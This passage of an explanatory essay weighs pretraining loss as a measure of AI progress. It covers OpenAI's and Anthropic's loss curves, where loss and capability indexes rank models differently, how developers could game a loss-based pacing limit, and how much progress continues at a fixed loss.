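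The last row assumes that the unpredictable part, E, is 0.6. Nobody knows its real value, and the closer it is to the present loss, the larger recent steps become.

### The bend in OpenAI's loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on 22 November 2026 to support a proposal for slowing AI development. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

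In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the prediction loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on text from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. They fitted two straight segments to the figures, leaving out an unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

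An uneven scale could explain a slope ratio of 2 much more easily than one of 7. Plotting perplexity instead of loss would shrink later steps relative to earlier ones, but only by about a fifth as loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, so the ratio would stay above 5. Plotting the logarithm of the amount by which loss exceeds a floor would increase the ratio. The bend is therefore in the loss figures and appears on all of these scales.

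The exact ratio is less certain because loss did not fall steadily over the earlier, slower segment. Most of the drop came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. Without GPT-3.5, the slope of that segment would be close to zero and the ratio far higher.

The bend may not show that AI research has sped up either. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, it then put two years of accumulated research into a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, and caught up quickly using computing power it already had. gw isn't certain that this happened but treats it as the default explanation. It would explain the long flat stretch, in which the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 averages only about 0.04 a year over the roughly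 three and a half years since GPT-4. Later models should help test the explanation, because the catching up would end once OpenAI had used its backlog of ideas.

Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. Toby Ord suspected this because OpenAI measured loss on code, and developers have trained recent models on more code. OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but mentions another possible problem. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose two models have a total loss of 250 on the same passage. If one tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25, although the models predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference.

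Comparing developers is harder still, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Loss falls over time in both companies' charts, but readers can compare only the shapes of the curves, not their heights. Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. At the recent end of the curve, loss agrees with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, because the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores clearly higher on the AECI than Claude Fable 5.2.

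### Where loss and capability disagree about order

Kaplan also placed OpenAI's models on the AECI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures, which appear here beside the capability estimates from Ho and colleagues:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Ho and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | 2.09 |
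| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 2.51 |

The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 lie between about 0.902 and 0.904, yet their AECI scores span 22 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their AECI scores are 130, 133 and 140.

No function that always assigns higher capability to lower loss can reproduce the AECI scores, because GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, about 0.876, but its AECI is 12 points lower. Near-ties in loss alone would not prove this, since a transform could in principle stretch the gap between 0.902 and 0.904 to cover 22 points, though nobody would have a reason to choose it.

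GPT-4.5 ranks ahead of o3 on loss but behind it on the AECI. Applying a monotone transform to either measure can't resolve this conflict, because it changes only the size of the gaps between models, not their order.

Measurement error is unlikely to explain the order of the models, given the size of the gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 and the known difference in their training. Ho and colleagues' capability scale puts the same four models in the same order, with o3 ahead of GPT-4.5 by 0.42 units, or about nine months of progress at their estimated pace. The two indexes are not fully independent, because both use much of the same public data and the same logistic curve.

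That difference in training is reinforcement learning, a second stage in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and receive rewards for good results. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Du and colleagues had found that models with equal loss performed equally well, but they tested models straight after pretraining, so their result is compatible with Kaplan's.

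AI models have been improving in at least two ways, in prediction and in what reinforcement learning adds, and combining them into a single number requires weighting them. GPT-4.5 is ahead in the first and o3 in the second, so which counts as more advanced depends on the purpose. o3 is the better choice for someone who wants problems solved today. A developer who wants a pretrained model to build on might prefer GPT-4.5, since Kaplan says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Charts that plot leading models by date tend to hide the choice of weights, because models have improved in both ways over the years.

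The disagreement matters more for Pachocki's proposal than uneven spacing would, because a limit requires only a reliable ranking of models. A limit of 150 on the AECI could be converted to any monotone transform of the AECI and would still stop the same models, so nobody has to know how much ability a point represents. But a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a model with low loss is at least fairly capable, while one with high loss isn't necessarily weak.

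Developers could also exploit the gap. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, which makes its loss infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A less obvious method would be to move half of the probability at every step onto a meaningless token and ignore that token when using the model. This halves the probability of every real token and adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss. The model's answers need not change, but the added loss is three times the fall from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably notice such crude tricks. They are less sure about changes such as a new training objective, where it may be unclear what counts as cheating.

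### Progress at a fixed loss

How much progress would continue if loss stopped falling? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this in November 2026 for open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download them. The sample contained 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

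ECI = a − b·loss + c·date.

The coefficient c, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, was 6.9 ECI points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The equation fitted well, with an R² of 0.90. The leading open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%).

This claim depends only weakly on how the ECI spaces its units, unlike most claims about the pace of progress. If two rates refer to the same level of capability, a smooth transform of the scale doesn't change their ratio, just as it doesn't change the slope ratio at a break. Similarly, "at a fixed loss" means the same thing whether the forecaster uses loss or perplexity. The estimate still depends somewhat on the scale, because Ivanov fitted straight lines to models at different levels. But stretching the ECI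 would affect the 52% estimate much less than it would affect a claim that progress had been steady.

Ivanov also tested Ord's worry about code by measuring loss on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, all of it newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the choice of text hardly affected the result. That reduces the worry for these models, though OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase and could give different results.

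The date in the equation stands for everything except pretraining loss, including better reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer. Ivanov infers that a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress if closed models behave like open ones, and admits that this is far from certain. The sample comes from a period when developers could improve both pretraining and reinforcement learning. If loss reached a limit, they would probably move staff and computing power to reinforcement learning, and progress at a fixed loss could then be faster than in any past data. It could also slow if reinforcement learning yields less and less from a given pretrained model.

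Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, pretraining loss could stay flat while AI gained the ability that forecasters most want to predict. Kaplan therefore proposes tracking loss together with a capability index for fully trained models, tests of whether those models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.
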